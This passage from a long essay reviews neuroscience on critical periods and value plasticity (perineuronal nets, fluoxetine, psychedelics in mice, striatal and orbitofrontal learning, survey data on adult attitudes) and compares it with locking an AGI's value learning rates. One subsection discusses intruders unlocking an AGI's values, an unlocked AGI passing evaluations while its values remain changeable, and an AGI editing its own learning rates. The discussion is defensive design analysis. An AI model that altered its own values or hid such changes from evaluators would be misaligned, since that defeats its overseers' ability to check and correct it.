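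Dissolving the nets *after* the mice had learned the fear had no such effect. Yong points out in *The guardians of fear* (2009) that the enzyme therefore couldn't be used to delete a traumatic memory that someone already has. The result also means that the nets do more than lock stored values in place. They seem to affect how the brain records a fear in the first place. Consistent with this, the enzyme reduced the strengthening of synapses by which the amygdala stores such memories.

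Poli, Viglione and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Disruption of Perineuronal Nets in Mice Lacking Crtl1*, confirmed the role of the nets without using an enzyme. They compared ten mice that lacked the link protein with ten ordinary mice. Both groups learned to fear a tone equally well, and without extinction, both still remembered it nine days later. But the mice with defective nets lost their fear faster during extinction and still froze less than the others 42 days afterwards. Their nets had been defective all their lives, so the experiment can't separate an effect on learning the fear from an effect on unlearning it.

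Perineuronal nets also matter for some memories of reward. Bernard and Prochiantz mention studies in which removing the nets from the amygdala or part of the prefrontal cortex of adult rats interfered with forming drug-related memories and with storing them again after recall. Existing valuations may therefore sometimes depend on the nets, even though the existing fears in Gogolla's mice did not.

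Adult mice with intact perineuronal nets can still learn new fears and learn that an old danger has passed, but they can't easily erase the original fear memory. This differs from setting a learning rate to zero, and might be better for some purposes. An AGI built this way could adapt its behaviour to a strange situation and return to its earlier values afterwards, including any bad ones.

### Feeding, rank and the limits of the comparison

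The hypothalamus, which on Byrnes's account is part of the source of reward, may have critical periods too. Carulli and Verhaagen mention that nets form in one of its regions, the arcuate nucleus, at the end of a period when neurons that regulate eating are especially sensitive to leptin, a hormone that signals how much fat the body has stored. If this period works like the one in the visual cortex, early conditions might help set how strongly an animal wants food for the rest of its life. The comparison is very uncertain, because the only evidence is that the nets form as the period ends, and because sensitivity to a hormone during growth isn't the same as learning what to want.

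*An Adolescent Sensitive Period for Social Dominance Hierarchy Plasticity* reports that experience, such as forced losses in contests, can change a mouse's rank during adolescence, and that deleting Lynx1 extends this plasticity into adulthood. Lynx1, which also limits plasticity in the visual cortex, thus seems to affect social behaviour, though rank is not itself a value.

Most of what researchers know about closure comes from studies of the senses, mainly in rodents. Closure in these studies is a matter of degree. *Monocular deprivation in adult mice alters visual acuity and single-unit activity* notes that young adult mice still show some ocular dominance plasticity, though less than juveniles. The details also vary between species. In the part of the amygdala most important for learned fear, perineuronal nets surround several kinds of neuron in rats, but in mice researchers have reported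 them only around excitatory neurons.

Critical periods close at different ages in different circuits, and nobody has shown one for values as a whole. A person's dislike of spiders, taste for sugar and sense of fairness presumably depend on different circuits, so they may become stable at different ages.

A designer who wanted values to settle while knowledge kept growing might also have to reverse the order in which the brain's circuits settle. The visual cortex, which supplies the world model with its most basic features, settles early. Carulli and Verhaagen describe looser, grainier perineuronal nets, like those of young animals, in the adult prefrontal cortex, which includes the orbitofrontal region and its value signals. They call these areas highly plastic.

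## Reopening critical periods with fluoxetine and psychedelics

If active brakes keep an adult circuit stable, a drug that releases them should make the circuit plastic again. Researchers have tested this in rats and mice with fluoxetine (the antidepressant Prozac) and with psychedelics such as LSD. Some of the experiments study eyesight, but others study learned fears and how rewarding the animals find company, which are closer to what people mean by values.

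### Fluoxetine and adult eyesight

Fluoxetine is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), so it slows the removal of the transmitter serotonin after neurons release it. In *The antidepressant fluoxetine restores plasticity in the adult visual cortex*, Maya-Vetencourt and colleagues (2008) gave adult rats fluoxetine in their drinking water for four weeks and closed one eye for the last week. In rats that drank plain water, the visual cortex opposite the closed eye still responded about 2.7 times as strongly to that eye as to the other, which is normal for an adult rat (an ocular dominance index of about 0.46). In the rats on fluoxetine, the two responses were equal (an index of about 0).

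The drug also helped to restore sight in an eye that had been kept shut since early life. The researchers closed one of each rat's eyes from the age of three weeks until adulthood, then opened it and closed the good eye for the last two weeks of treatment. They measured sharpness of vision by the finest stripes to which the cortex responded. For the weak eye, this was 0.62 stripe cycles per degree of the visual field without fluoxetine and 0.97 with it, close to the 1.06 of a good eye. Each group had only five rats, but a swimming test, in which the rats had to head for a striped panel to find a hidden platform, gave a similar result.

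Fluoxetine lowered the level of the inhibitory transmitter GABA in the visual cortex. When the researchers infused the cortex with diazepam, which strengthens GABA's effect, fluoxetine no longer restored plasticity. This fits the idea that inhibition in the adult cortex helps limit plasticity.

Fluoxetine alone did not change the balance between the eyes. In *Chronic imaging through “transparent skull” in mice*, the index of this balance stayed at 0.16 in treated adult mice while both eyes were open, and fell to −0.05 after one eye had been closed for a week. Eero Castrén, a neuroscientist who took part in the rat study, likewise says in an account from Jagiellonian University that rats given the drug without a patch over the good eye did not see any better with the weak one.

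Other laboratories have had mixed results. *Fluoxetine increases plasticity and modulates the proteomic profile* reports a similar shift in adult mice after only three days with one eye closed. But *Environmental enrichment accelerates ocular dominance plasticity in mouse visual cortex* describes mice that lost their plasticity after moving from stimulating cages to standard ones. Three weeks of fluoxetine didn't bring it back, though access to a running wheel did.

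It is also unclear whether fluoxetine returns the cortex to a juvenile state. Beshara, Beston and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Fluoxetine and Visual Experience on Glutamatergic and GABAergic Synaptic Proteins*, expected treated adult rats to have more juvenile synapses, but found a new mixture that favoured the mature forms of the main receptors. "Reopening" may therefore mean that the circuit regains earlier abilities without returning to its earlier state.

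### Fluoxetine and learned fear

In 2011, Nina Karpova, Castrén and their colleagues at the University of Helsinki tested fluoxetine's effect on a learned fear in mice. Scientific American describes how they taught mice to fear a tone, then moved them to a different cage for extinction training, in which the tone played without shocks. Nabel and Morishita report that mice that had been on fluoxetine for three weeks learned the fear normally but lost it faster during extinction training, and lost it permanently.

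Neither the drug nor extinction alone had this lasting effect. According to the review *Serotonergic Modulation of Conditioned Fear*, in mice that received both, fear did not return with time or a change of surroundings, and their perineuronal nets looked more like those of young animals.

Timing matters for correcting an existing valuation. The enzyme that dissolves the nets had to reach the amygdala before the mice learned the fear, but fluoxetine can evidently work afterwards. *Activation of TrkB in Parvalbumin interneurons* mentions that two weeks of the drug after the shocks also promoted erasure.

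*The Combination of Long-term Ketamine and Extinction Training Contributes to Fear Erasure* (Ju, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result from another laboratory. Male mice received ten pairings of a tone with a shock and began extinction training two weeks later. A week after extinction, mice on fluoxetine froze less than untreated mice, both in the extinction cage and in the cage where they had received the shocks. Ketamine also worked at the two higher doses when injected daily for 22 days, but not when injected only before the extinction sessions. Every group went through extinction, so this experiment can't confirm that either drug needs it to work.

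Other experiments suggest the opposite. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study in which 22 days of antidepressant treatment slowed extinction in rats, but nine days did not. One of the drugs was citalopram, an SSRI like fluoxetine. *Reproductive experience alters the effects of diazepam and fluoxetine on anxiety-like behaviour* reports that fluoxetine did not help female rats remember extinction, and that those that had never given birth froze more later in the training.

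Heesbeen, Bijlsma and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of SSRIs on fear learning*, pooled 275 animal experiments and nine human ones from this literature. On average, SSRIs helped subjects unlearn their fear of a cue. But the results varied widely, and the researchers thought that journals had probably published too few of the failures. They also raised the possibility that SSRIs simply dampen fear in general. If so, an animal on the drug might freeze less without valuing the tone any differently. Karpova's mice are better evidence than most because the drug had no lasting effect without extinction.

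Adding a drug to therapy has not reliably improved results for people with anxiety disorders. Psychiatric News' *What Is the Link Between SSRIs and Fear Extinction?* (2013) quotes a researcher who calls the combination "sometimes equal, sometimes better, sometimes worse".

### An adolescent window for social reward

Fear is a single, rather simple valuation. Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, studied how mice come to value something because of the company they had there. They used a test called conditioned place preference, which works like this:

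1. A mouse explores a box for 30 minutes. Each half of the box has a different kind of bedding, and the researchers record how long the mouse spends on each.
2. The mouse lives with its cage mates for 24 hours on one kind of bedding.
3. It lives alone for 24 hours on the other kind.
4. It returns to the box for another 30 minutes, without company.

A mouse that spent 900 seconds on the social bedding at first and 1,080 seconds afterwards would score 1,080/900 = 1.2. A score of 1 means the mouse has learned no preference.

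The researchers tested male mice at 14 ages. The learned preference peaked at 42 days, around sexual maturity, and had disappeared by 98 days, when mice are fully adult. Females showed much the same pattern. Adults still learned as strongly as adolescents to prefer a place where they had received cocaine, so they had not lost the general ability to connect places with rewards.

A preference could fade because the value function has become less plastic or because the source of reward has changed. Suppose a bedding starts with a value of 0, company gives a reward of 10 and the learning rate is 0.1. One update raises the bedding's value to 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the value rises by only 0.5 in an older mouse, the learning rate may have halved, which would mean less plasticity, or the reward from company may have halved, which would mean a change in the source of reward. The bedding test gives the same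 result in both cases. *Psychedelics reopening windows of development in mice* (Eisenkoeck, 2023), a comment on the later work, describes treated adults as finding social experiences more rewarding, which sounds more like a change in the source of reward.

Nardou and colleagues favour a change in plasticity as the explanation, and they have some direct evidence. Oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals between neurons, weakened certain synapses in the nucleus accumbens much less in brain slices from adults than in slices from adolescents. Another form of plasticity at the same synapses did not decline with age.

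### MDMA reopens the window

MDMA, or ecstasy, makes people feel unusually warm towards others, and earlier work had shown that it stimulates oxytocin neurons. Nardou and colleagues injected adult mice with a single dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, then waited 48 hours so that the drug would have left the body before the bedding test. The 11 mice given MDMA learned to prefer the social bedding, while the 13 mice injected with salt water did not. The effect began within six hours and lasted at least two weeks, but was gone by four weeks.

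Like MDMA, cocaine is rewarding and changes synapses, but it did not reopen the critical period, so neither property can be enough. MDMA didn't alter how strongly mice learned to like a place where they received cocaine.

The researchers traced the effect to the nucleus accumbens. MDMA delivered only to that region reopened the critical period, and a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors prevented this. Adult mice also learned again to prefer the social bedding without MDMA, when the researchers used light to activate oxytocin-releasing fibres there for half an hour.

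### Four more drugs

*Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MDMA reopens this period because it makes users more sociable. The study used four drugs that are not known for the same effect, and all four reopened the period in adult male mice. In the table, "last seen open" and "first seen closed" are times after a single injection, and doses are per kilogram of body weight.

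| Drug | Dose | Last seen open | First seen closed | Main effects in people last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 3 mg | 2 days | 1 week | 30–120 minutes |
| Psilocybin | 0.3 mg | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 3–6 hours |
| MDMA | 10 mg | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 3–6 hours |
| LSD | 0.001 mg | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 8–10 hours |
| Ibogaine | 40 mg | 4 weeks | not by 4 weeks | 36–72 hours |

Drugs whose effects last longer in people kept the critical period open longer in mice. Nardou and colleagues call the two durations proportional, but they tested only five drugs at a few time points, which is enough to show little more than that the drugs rank in the same order on both. Increasing the dose of LSD 50-fold did not keep the critical period open any longer.

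The drugs have no obvious common target. Blocking the serotonin 2A receptor, through which LSD and psilocybin alter perception, stopped those two from reopening the critical period but did not stop MDMA or ketamine. In mice lacking the signalling protein β-arrestin-2, LSD and MDMA did not reopen it, but ketamine and ibogaine still did.

The researchers therefore looked for a later step that the drugs have in common. They found 65 genes in the nucleus accumbens whose activity differed between when the window was open and when it was closed. Several of the most affected genes help build or reshape the extracellular matrix, the material between cells. Perineuronal nets are a dense form of this matrix. Nardou and colleagues propose that the drugs cause the matrix to partly break down, which allows synapses to change.

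This would connect the social critical period to the brakes on plasticity in the visual cortex, but the evidence is indirect. The experiment used three samples per condition, and a statistical analysis linked the 65 genes mainly to the growth of blood vessels and tissue. The gene for one matrix protein became more active and the gene for an enzyme that breaks down the matrix became less active, the opposite of what a breakdown would seem to require. Nardou and colleagues interpret these changes as compensation by the brain. A stronger test would be to dissolve the matrix directly and then repeat the bedding experiment.

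They also suggest that psychedelics might be a "master key" for reopening many critical periods, and cite evidence that repeated ketamine reopens the one for ocular dominance. Lepow, Morishita and Yehuda (2021), in *Critical Period Plasticity as a Framework for Psychedelic-Assisted Psychotherapy*, had already considered a master key unlikely, because critical periods in different circuits probably don't all share one mechanism.

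### Why the setting matters

MDMA did not reopen the critical period for social learning in mice that received it in isolation. The mice had to be with other mice around the time of the dose, and they then needed something to learn, which the bedding test provided.

The temporal-difference update helps to explain the second requirement. Suppose a tone has a value of −5 and its learning rate is zero. If a drug raises the rate to 0.1 but the mouse never hears the tone, the value stays at −5. If the mouse hears the tone and no shock follows, the error is +5 and the value rises to −4.5. If a shock worse than usual follows, with a reward of −9, the error is −4 and the value falls to −5.4. The drug changes the learning rate, but the mouse's experience determines whether the value rises or falls. This example leaves out the second memory that extinction normally creates in adults.

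Recordings from brain slices support this picture. In slices from mice given a psychedelic two days earlier, signals at synapses in the nucleus accumbens were normal until the researchers added oxytocin, which made them less frequent. Oxytocin did not have this effect in slices from mice given saline or cocaine. Neuroscientists call this kind of change metaplasticity, meaning that synapses have become readier to change but have not yet changed.

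Lepow and colleagues apply the same idea to therapy. They point out that many people take psychedelics recreationally without recovering from mental illness, and that some suffer psychological harm. In their view, the drug may loosen the brakes on plasticity while therapy supplies the experience the patient needs, as an eye patch does for a child with amblyopia.

The setting may also determine which critical period reopens. Gül Dölen, the senior researcher on both mouse studies, suggests in BrainFacts' *Psychedelics Can Reopen Periods of Heightened Brain Plasticity* that someone relearning to walk after a stroke might combine MDMA with intensive physical therapy. The bedding experiments don't test this proposed treatment.

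Experiments on fear in mice show that psilocybin can change learned responses in an unwanted direction. *Psilocybin Enhances Cued Fear Extinction and Extinction Recall* (2025) reports that the drug helped male mice unlearn a fear and later remember that they had unlearned it. In *Acute psilocybin or ethocybin leads to a sustained increase in Pavlovian aversion* (2026), male mice received psilocybin after learning to associate a tone with shocks, and their fear memory became stronger. The two studies used different procedures, so what the mice experienced on the drug may not fully explain the difference. In *Learning as the unifying mechanism of psychedelic action* (2025), Caulfield, Young and Mehta think that changes in learning could explain both the benefits and the harms of psychedelics in people.

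### A failed replication

*A multi-institutional investigation of psilocybin's effects on mouse behavior* (Lu, White and colleagues, 2025) is the most serious challenge to the social reward results. Five laboratories ran the same experiments, with about 200 male and female mice in each. Psilocybin had several clear effects while it was active, but the laboratories found no change in social reward learning. Lu and colleagues concluded that the drug's lasting effects in mice may be weaker and less consistent than earlier work suggested.

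This result doesn't settle whether psychedelics reopen critical periods. The five laboratories used 2 milligrams per kilogram, nearly seven times the dose in the 2023 study, which found that the effect depended on the dose. They also tested only psilocybin, so the results for MDMA, LSD, ketamine and ibogaine still stand, though they come from a single research group. But the original psilocybin experiment used 15 treated mice, and a general property of psychedelics should probably appear at other doses and in other laboratories.

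Psilocybin's social effects seem hard to summarise. *Psilocybin modulates social behaviour in male and female mice* (Shadani, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) found that males were more sociable towards a cage mate a day after the drug, and that after a week females had shifted towards familiar mice over new ones. The study did not include the bedding test, but its results make it less plausible that psilocybin simply restores an adolescent openness to company in adults.

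The tests may be part of the problem. Some measure how long a rodent spends on a kind of bedding, which is very different from friendship or loyalty. The Transmitter's *Psychedelics research in rodents has a behavior problem* reports that researchers developed many of the standard tests to screen drugs, and that some neuroscientists now want subtler tasks.

### Thin evidence in people

There is little evidence that these drugs reopen a critical period for human values. In 2021, Lepow and colleagues noted that researchers lacked a test that could detect a reopened critical period in a person. Without such a test, researchers cannot tell whether a lasting change after a psychedelic comes from renewed plasticity, a better mood, the therapy or a memorable experience.

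Shadani and colleagues cite human studies in which psilocybin increased empathy or reduced the feeling of being excluded, and others in which single doses led to lasting improvements in social functioning. But they note that the findings on empathy and sociable behaviour are inconsistent. Feeling more connected to people is also different from valuing them more, though it might lead to that.

The larger trials were designed to treat illness. *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* (Glatman Zaretsky, Jagodnik and colleagues, 2023) describes trials in which patients with post-traumatic stress disorder took MDMA as part of psychotherapy. By the end, only about a third still met the criteria for the disorder. That is a large change in how people respond to memories of danger, and it may involve the kind of fear valuation that researchers study in mice. But a veteran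 who no longer relives a battle could still care about the same people and causes as before.

Surveys are even weaker evidence. *Examining associations between MDMA/ecstasy and classic psychedelic use and impairments* compares drug use with social functioning among American adults, but people who choose to take MDMA may already differ from others. A better study would assign the drug at random, measure people's values beforehand and again months later, and vary their experiences in the weeks between. If the mouse results carried over to humans, people who had different experiences should end up with different values.

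### Unlocking an engineered agent

A lock like the brain's would let designers correct mistakes. Suppose an AGI's value function had come to favour flattery. The designers could raise the learning rate for that valuation, give the AGI experiences in which honesty turned out better, and then lower the rate again. Karpova's results in mice suggest that this can work on an existing valuation. The drugs did not change cocaine learning, which suggests that designers might be able to reopen one part of the value function and leave others alone.

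The same procedure would also let someone make the AGI worse. Fluoxetine helped rats regain sight in a weak eye, but in rats with healthy eyes, it allowed a week with one eye closed to disrupt the normal balance between the two eyes. Whoever controlled the AGI's experiences while its values were unlocked would decide whether it got better or worse.

Guarding a single mechanism might not be enough to keep an AGI's values from changing. Five drugs that act on different receptors reopened the critical period for social learning, as did a beam of light, and presumably none of them had helped close it. An AGI's designers would have to consider every process that could affect its learning rates, including the AGI's own changes to its code.

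The risk also depends on how long the window stays open. LSD's effects in people last less than half a day, but in mice the social window stayed open for three weeks. If an engineered lock were equally slow to close, an intruder could release it briefly, and the AGI's everyday experience could then change its values without further interference. Designers making a legitimate correction would have to control what the AGI experienced for the whole period, and then check that the lock had closed.

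That check would have to measure plasticity itself, not just the AGI's present values or behaviour. In mice given a psychedelic, synapses looked normal until oxytocin was added, and fluoxetine didn't change the balance between the eyes until one eye was closed. A newly unlocked AGI might likewise give an evaluator all the right answers. The evaluator could instead read the learning rates, if they were stored openly in the code, or give a copy of the AGI new experiences and measure how far its values moved.

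## How far adult brains keep revising what they value

Adult animals can change what they value without any drug. A monkey can learn in a few minutes which of two pictures will bring a drink, and a mouse can switch its preference between two water spouts several times in one session. Yet some learned values last for months. The adult brain seems to combine quick changes with lasting values by learning values at several speeds at once.

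### How dopamine changes a synapse

Neurons in the cortex connect to neurons in the striatum through synapses. On the usual account, such a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on whether its activity coincides with dopamine. In simplified form, the change in its strength, w, is:

Δw = α × x × y × d

Here x is the activity of the cortical neuron, y is the activity of the striatal neuron, and d is how far dopamine rises above or falls below its usual level. Suppose the cortical neuron responds to a picture. If the picture appears and an unexpected drink follows, all three terms are positive and the synapse strengthens, so the picture will excite the striatum more next time. If the drink arrives as expected, d is about 0 and the synapse doesn't change. If an expected drink doesn't come, d is negative and the synapse weakens.

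This is a form of gated updating, because a synapse keeps its strength unless it is active while dopamine is changing. The learning rate, α, could differ between parts of the striatum.

### Quick and lasting values in the monkey striatum

The caudate nucleus is a long, curved part of the striatum with a thick head at the front and a thin tail at the back. In *Separate groups of dopamine neurons innervate caudate head and tail*, Kim, Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka (2014) recorded from neurons at both ends while monkeys dealt with two kinds of value.

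For the flexible kind, a monkey saw two abstract pictures. Looking at one earned a drink and the other earned nothing, and the two swapped roles without warning every 30 to 40 trials. For the stable kind, the monkey learned sets of eight pictures, of which four always brought a drink and four never did. It practised each set on more than four days. The researchers showed the pictures again on a later day, when drinks no longer depended on which picture appeared. The three monkeys learned 272, 456 and 608 pictures.

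Neurons in the head tracked the flexible values but responded little to the stable, long-learned ones. Neurons in the tail did the opposite. In an earlier experiment with one of these monkeys, the laboratory found that the monkey had trouble choosing by flexible values when the head region was temporarily switched off, and by stable values when the tail region was. This is stronger evidence that the monkey used separate circuits than the recordings alone, which could have reflected some other difference between the tasks.

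The stable values can last for months. The tail sends signals to the substantia nigra pars reticulata, which helps control where the eyes turn. Researchers at the same institute taught two monkeys the values of more than 600 pictures each and recorded from 151 neurons in this region. Of these neurons, 86% responded differently to good and bad pictures. The researchers then kept some of the pictures out of sight for 108 to 165 days, while the monkeys learned many others. They scored how well a neuron's responses separated good pictures from bad, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.77 for pictures the monkeys had practised within the past 20 days and 0.74 for those they had not seen for over 100 days, a difference that could be due to chance.

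The monkeys' tendency to look at the good pictures weakened over the same months, so the values in these neurons outlasted some of the behaviour. The experiment shows that the values didn't fade by themselves and that other learning didn't overwrite them. But the monkeys had no reason to revise values for pictures they never saw, so the experiment can't show how well those values would have withstood contrary evidence.

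A low learning rate could explain much of the difference between head and tail. Suppose a picture starts with a value of 0 and a drink is worth 1. With two invented learning rates, the value after each kind of experience would be:

| Experience with the picture | Fast circuit (α = 0.5) | Slow circuit (α = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 showings with a drink | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 200 showings with a drink | 1.00 | 0.98 |
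| 5 more showings without one | 0.03 | 0.89 |

Brief changes have little effect on the slow circuit, but it gradually records anything that stays true. If the drink started or stopped every 30 showings, the slow value would waver between about 0.35 and 0.65 and never settle on good or bad. A circuit like this doesn't need a separate way to identify reliable values, because only consistent ones can build up in it.

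The slow circuit also lags behind the monkey's choices. In the experiments on the substantia nigra, after two pictures swapped values, one monkey was already choosing the newly good picture between the third and seventh trials, while its neurons there still slightly favoured the previously good one. A faster circuit was presumably guiding its choices.

To look for the source of the two speeds, Kim and colleagues also traced which dopamine neurons connect to each end of the caudate, using dyes that travel backwards along axons. In one monkey, 1,059 of the labelled neurons reached the head and 455 reached the tail, but only nine reached both. In the other, the numbers were 557, 270 and four. The two groups might send different signals, or they might send the same signal, which would cause strong but brief changes in the head and weak but lasting ones in the tail. Tracing the connections can't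 show which explanation is right, and Kim and colleagues present both as hypotheses.

People may have a similar arrangement. *Primate ventral striatum maintains neural representations of the value of previously rewarded objects* reports that the lower part of the striatum holds long-term values in both humans and monkeys. After five days of learning about objects, people's caudate head responded no differently to good and bad objects. The lower striatum includes the nucleus accumbens, which became very active when salt-starved rats saw the salt lever. The same region may therefore help both to store lasting values and to change a cue's appeal immediately when the body's needs change.

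### Two speeds in the orbitofrontal cortex

A single brain region can also learn at two speeds, by changing its synapses slowly and its activity quickly. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested this in adult mice that licked one of two spouts for water. On each trial, one spout had, for example, a 60% chance of receiving a new drop and the other a 10% chance. The better side changed every 60 to 80 trials, without a cue.

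Within each session, the mice had to work out which side was currently better. Over many sessions, they had to learn a good way of doing this, which was to favour the side that had recently given rewards. Researchers call this combination meta-reinforcement learning because the slow learning improves the faster learning.

Hattori and colleagues compared the mice with an artificial neural network trained on the same task by an actor-critic method. They updated the network's weights only between sessions, each of which had 500 trials. After enough sessions, the network could switch sides mid-session while its weights stayed fixed. It kept track of recent rewards in its ongoing activity.

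To find out whether mice do something similar, the researchers blocked synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). They used a protein that, under blue light, inhibits an enzyme required for synapses to strengthen. The light came on for three seconds after every choice, for 30 sessions. During the first five days, the five treated mice did about as well as five untreated littermates. After that, the treated mice fell behind. They eventually learned to base their choices on recent rewards, but more slowly.

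The result was different in mice that already knew the task. Hattori and colleagues trained five more mice normally and then blocked synaptic change in every other session. They detected no effect, and the mice still shifted their choices when the better side changed. With only five mice, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and the protein doesn't block every form of synaptic change. Still, the trained mice evidently did not need this kind of plasticity in the OFC to revise their preferences from one trial to the next.

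The mice did need activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). When the researchers silenced it on about 13% of trials, the mice largely stopped basing their choices on recent rewards and fell back on a habitual preference for one side. They mostly recovered on the following trials, which suggests that other regions had also stored information about the rewards.

These mice illustrate Demski's point that a system can adapt while its weights stay fixed. Setting the learning rate in a trained mouse's OFC to zero would preserve its method of revising values, which the synapses seem to store, but the mouse would still revise its values.

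The pattern of OFC activity that represented value also changed a good deal between sessions early in the mice's training, and less later on. The way the mice used past rewards became steadier over the same period. Circuits in the visual cortex settle largely at a certain age, but these mice were adults from the start, so practice seems the likelier cause. *The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* describes another OFC circuit in mice, used in choosing between juices, that remained stable over recordings of up to 40 weeks.

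### A value signal that carries the past forward

An estimate of value can help an animal choose or help it learn from what happens next. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* separated these two uses with a task in which rats chose between two choice ports but received water at one of two separate outcome ports. Each choice port led to a particular outcome port 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time. One outcome port gave water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these odds reversed unpredictably. The rats therefore had to learn the values of the outcome ports and use them to calculate the values of the choice ports.

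In recordings from six rats, 36% of 477 single neurons or small clusters in the orbitofrontal cortex reflected the value of the outcome port the rat was visiting, while only 7% reflected the difference in value between the two choice ports. In nine rats, silencing the region while the rat was at the outcome port made its next choice depend less on what it had learned, but silencing it between the end of the reward and the next choice had no detectable effect.

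The errors the rats made suggest what the signal was for. Suppose a rat updates the value of an outcome port like this:

new value = a × old value + b × reward + (1 − a − b) × average reward

Let a be 0.6, b be 0.4 and the average reward be 0.5. If a port has a value of 0.8 and a visit brings no water, its new value is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If silencing the OFC cuts a to 0.2, the remaining weight of 0.4 goes to the average reward, and the new value is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.36. The latest visit counts as much as before, but earlier visits count for less. In the rats, silencing the OFC on one trial likewise didn't change how that trial's result affected the next choice, but it weakened the influence of the two trials before it.

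On this reading, the OFC helps an animal's past experience shape its updated values. A designer who suppressed a similar signal to stop values from changing could make them change more, because past experience would then do less to limit the effect of each new experience.

Silencing the OFC of Hattori's mice just before a choice reduced their use of past rewards, whereas silencing the rats' OFC before a choice seemed to do nothing. The species, tasks and silencing methods all differed. The rat researchers already knew of conflicting studies, including one in mice and one in primates in which disturbing the region disrupted choices between flavoured drinks. They suggest that the OFC might help revise an animal's strategy whenever that is needed, which could be straight after a reward in one task and just before a choice in another. That would reconcile the results, but they proposed it after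 the fact. The evidence that the OFC contributes to learning is stronger than the evidence that it plays no part in choosing.

### Erasing an old value

Lasting values in adults may be easier to remove than ordinary extinction suggests. Extinction, which presents a cue without its outcome, usually leaves the original memory in place. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* confirms this limitation but reports that presenting the outcome without the cue can erase the memory.

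We can see why this might work with some invented numbers. Suppose an animal hears a bell 100 times and gets food each time, then hears 100 more bells without food. Food has followed only half the bells, but every meal still came after a bell. If the animal instead gets 100 extra meals without a bell, only half its meals have followed one, so the bell seems less necessary. An animal that learns by looking back from each meal to what came before it would notice the extra meals but not the extra bells.

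The two procedures also depend on different parts of the brain. After ordinary extinction, animals quickly respond to the cue again once the outcome returns, and this recovery needs activity in the OFC at the time of the outcome. Erasing the memory with the reversed procedure needs dopamine activity at the time of the outcome. With the right experience, the adult brain can therefore undo a learned association without a drug to reopen a critical period. Tests of an engineered lock could miss a similar weakness, because a value that withstood thousands of experiences of one kind might change after another kind that the evaluators hadn't tried.

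Even the pleasantness of a reward can change. *Devaluing memories of reward* describes experiments in which researchers reactivated dopamine cells that had been active while the memory of a reward was losing its value. The animals then seemed to enjoy sugar less. Changing how much an animal enjoys a reward comes closer to changing what it ultimately wants than changing its response to a cue does.

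Keeping what was learned earlier can also be useful. *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex* reports that rats' orbitofrontal cortex kept representing a rule they had learned about odours while they learned a conflicting one, and that this helped them learn the new rule. The rats were adding to what they knew, which is safer than overwriting it if the old rule may apply again.

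### Do people's attitudes settle by adulthood?

Surveys that question the same people several times give a much broader view of adult stability, though a cruder one. They measure what people say they believe and do, so the values in question are values as shown in behaviour. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two simple models of how a person's answers develop. In the first, people keep updating:

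this year's answer = last answer + new influences

In the second, each person has a settled baseline:

this year's answer = baseline + temporary influences

Suppose a woman rates twice, on a scale from 1 to 4, how far she agrees that a working mother can have just as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home. She answers 2, then 4. If she has really updated her view, the best guess for her third answer is about 4, and her first answer doesn't improve that guess. If she has a settled baseline, both answers are equally good evidence of it, and the best guess is nearer to 3.

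Kiley and Vaisey applied this reasoning to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using answers from people who took part between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but fitted the settled model better. Most of the apparent change was either short-lived or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, as expected if people are still forming their views in early adulthood. A later analysis of more than 500 questions from the same survey, using a different statistical method, found even stronger evidence that most answers reflect dispositions formed before adulthood.

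A person with a settled baseline can still give different answers at different times. Someone with no clear opinion may answer almost at random, but those answers will still scatter around a steady average. The settled model therefore covers both firm convictions and questions the person has hardly thought about.

A society's values can also change greatly even when individual adults' values are settled. In a 1972 survey, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. If adults seldom change their minds for good, much of a shift like this must come from younger generations replacing older ones. An AGI that ran for decades would have no such turnover unless its makers replaced it, so any moral progress it made would have to come from changes within its own mind.

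Changes in how often people went to church, how they socialised or which party they belonged to were more likely to persist than changes in private attitudes. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that other people and institutions may support a lasting change better than a person's wish to be consistent does. If they are right, part of what keeps human values steady lies outside the brain, and an AGI that copied only the brain would lack it.

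Some researchers disagree that adults are so settled. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that the evidence for stability comes from surveys that follow people only briefly. Longer surveys have found changes in attitudes and values after major life transitions. The paper draws on six of these longer surveys and proposes a model that allows for both early influence and later change.

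*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* accepts that lasting change in most attitudes, values and practices is infrequent in adulthood. But it argues that the two sides disagree partly because they asked *whether* people change rather than *how much*. It proposes measuring what share of the lasting differences in a survey comes from change within individuals. If differences already present at the start accounted for nine units of variance and later personal change for one, the share would be 10%. A designer would need to know this share as well as the number of people who change, because a few large changes could do more harm than many small ones.

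Stable survey answers don't by themselves show that a person's values have low plasticity. Even with a high learning rate, a value stops changing once it matches the rewards that follow, as the value of the street corner does while the bakery stays the same. Many adults keep the same friends, work and neighbourhood for years, which may be part of why their values stay stable. Changes after major life transitions fit this explanation, though a survey can't separate it from others. An AGI with the same learning rates as a person might be less stable if its circumstances changed much faster.

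### Reliable values and good ones

A particular valuation becomes slow to change after it has held true many times, but the animal experiments give little support to the idea that adult brains slow changes in values generally. The monkeys kept learning the values of hundreds of new pictures, and the trained mice kept switching sides. A brain can therefore have firm values for familiar things and very changeable ones for new things.

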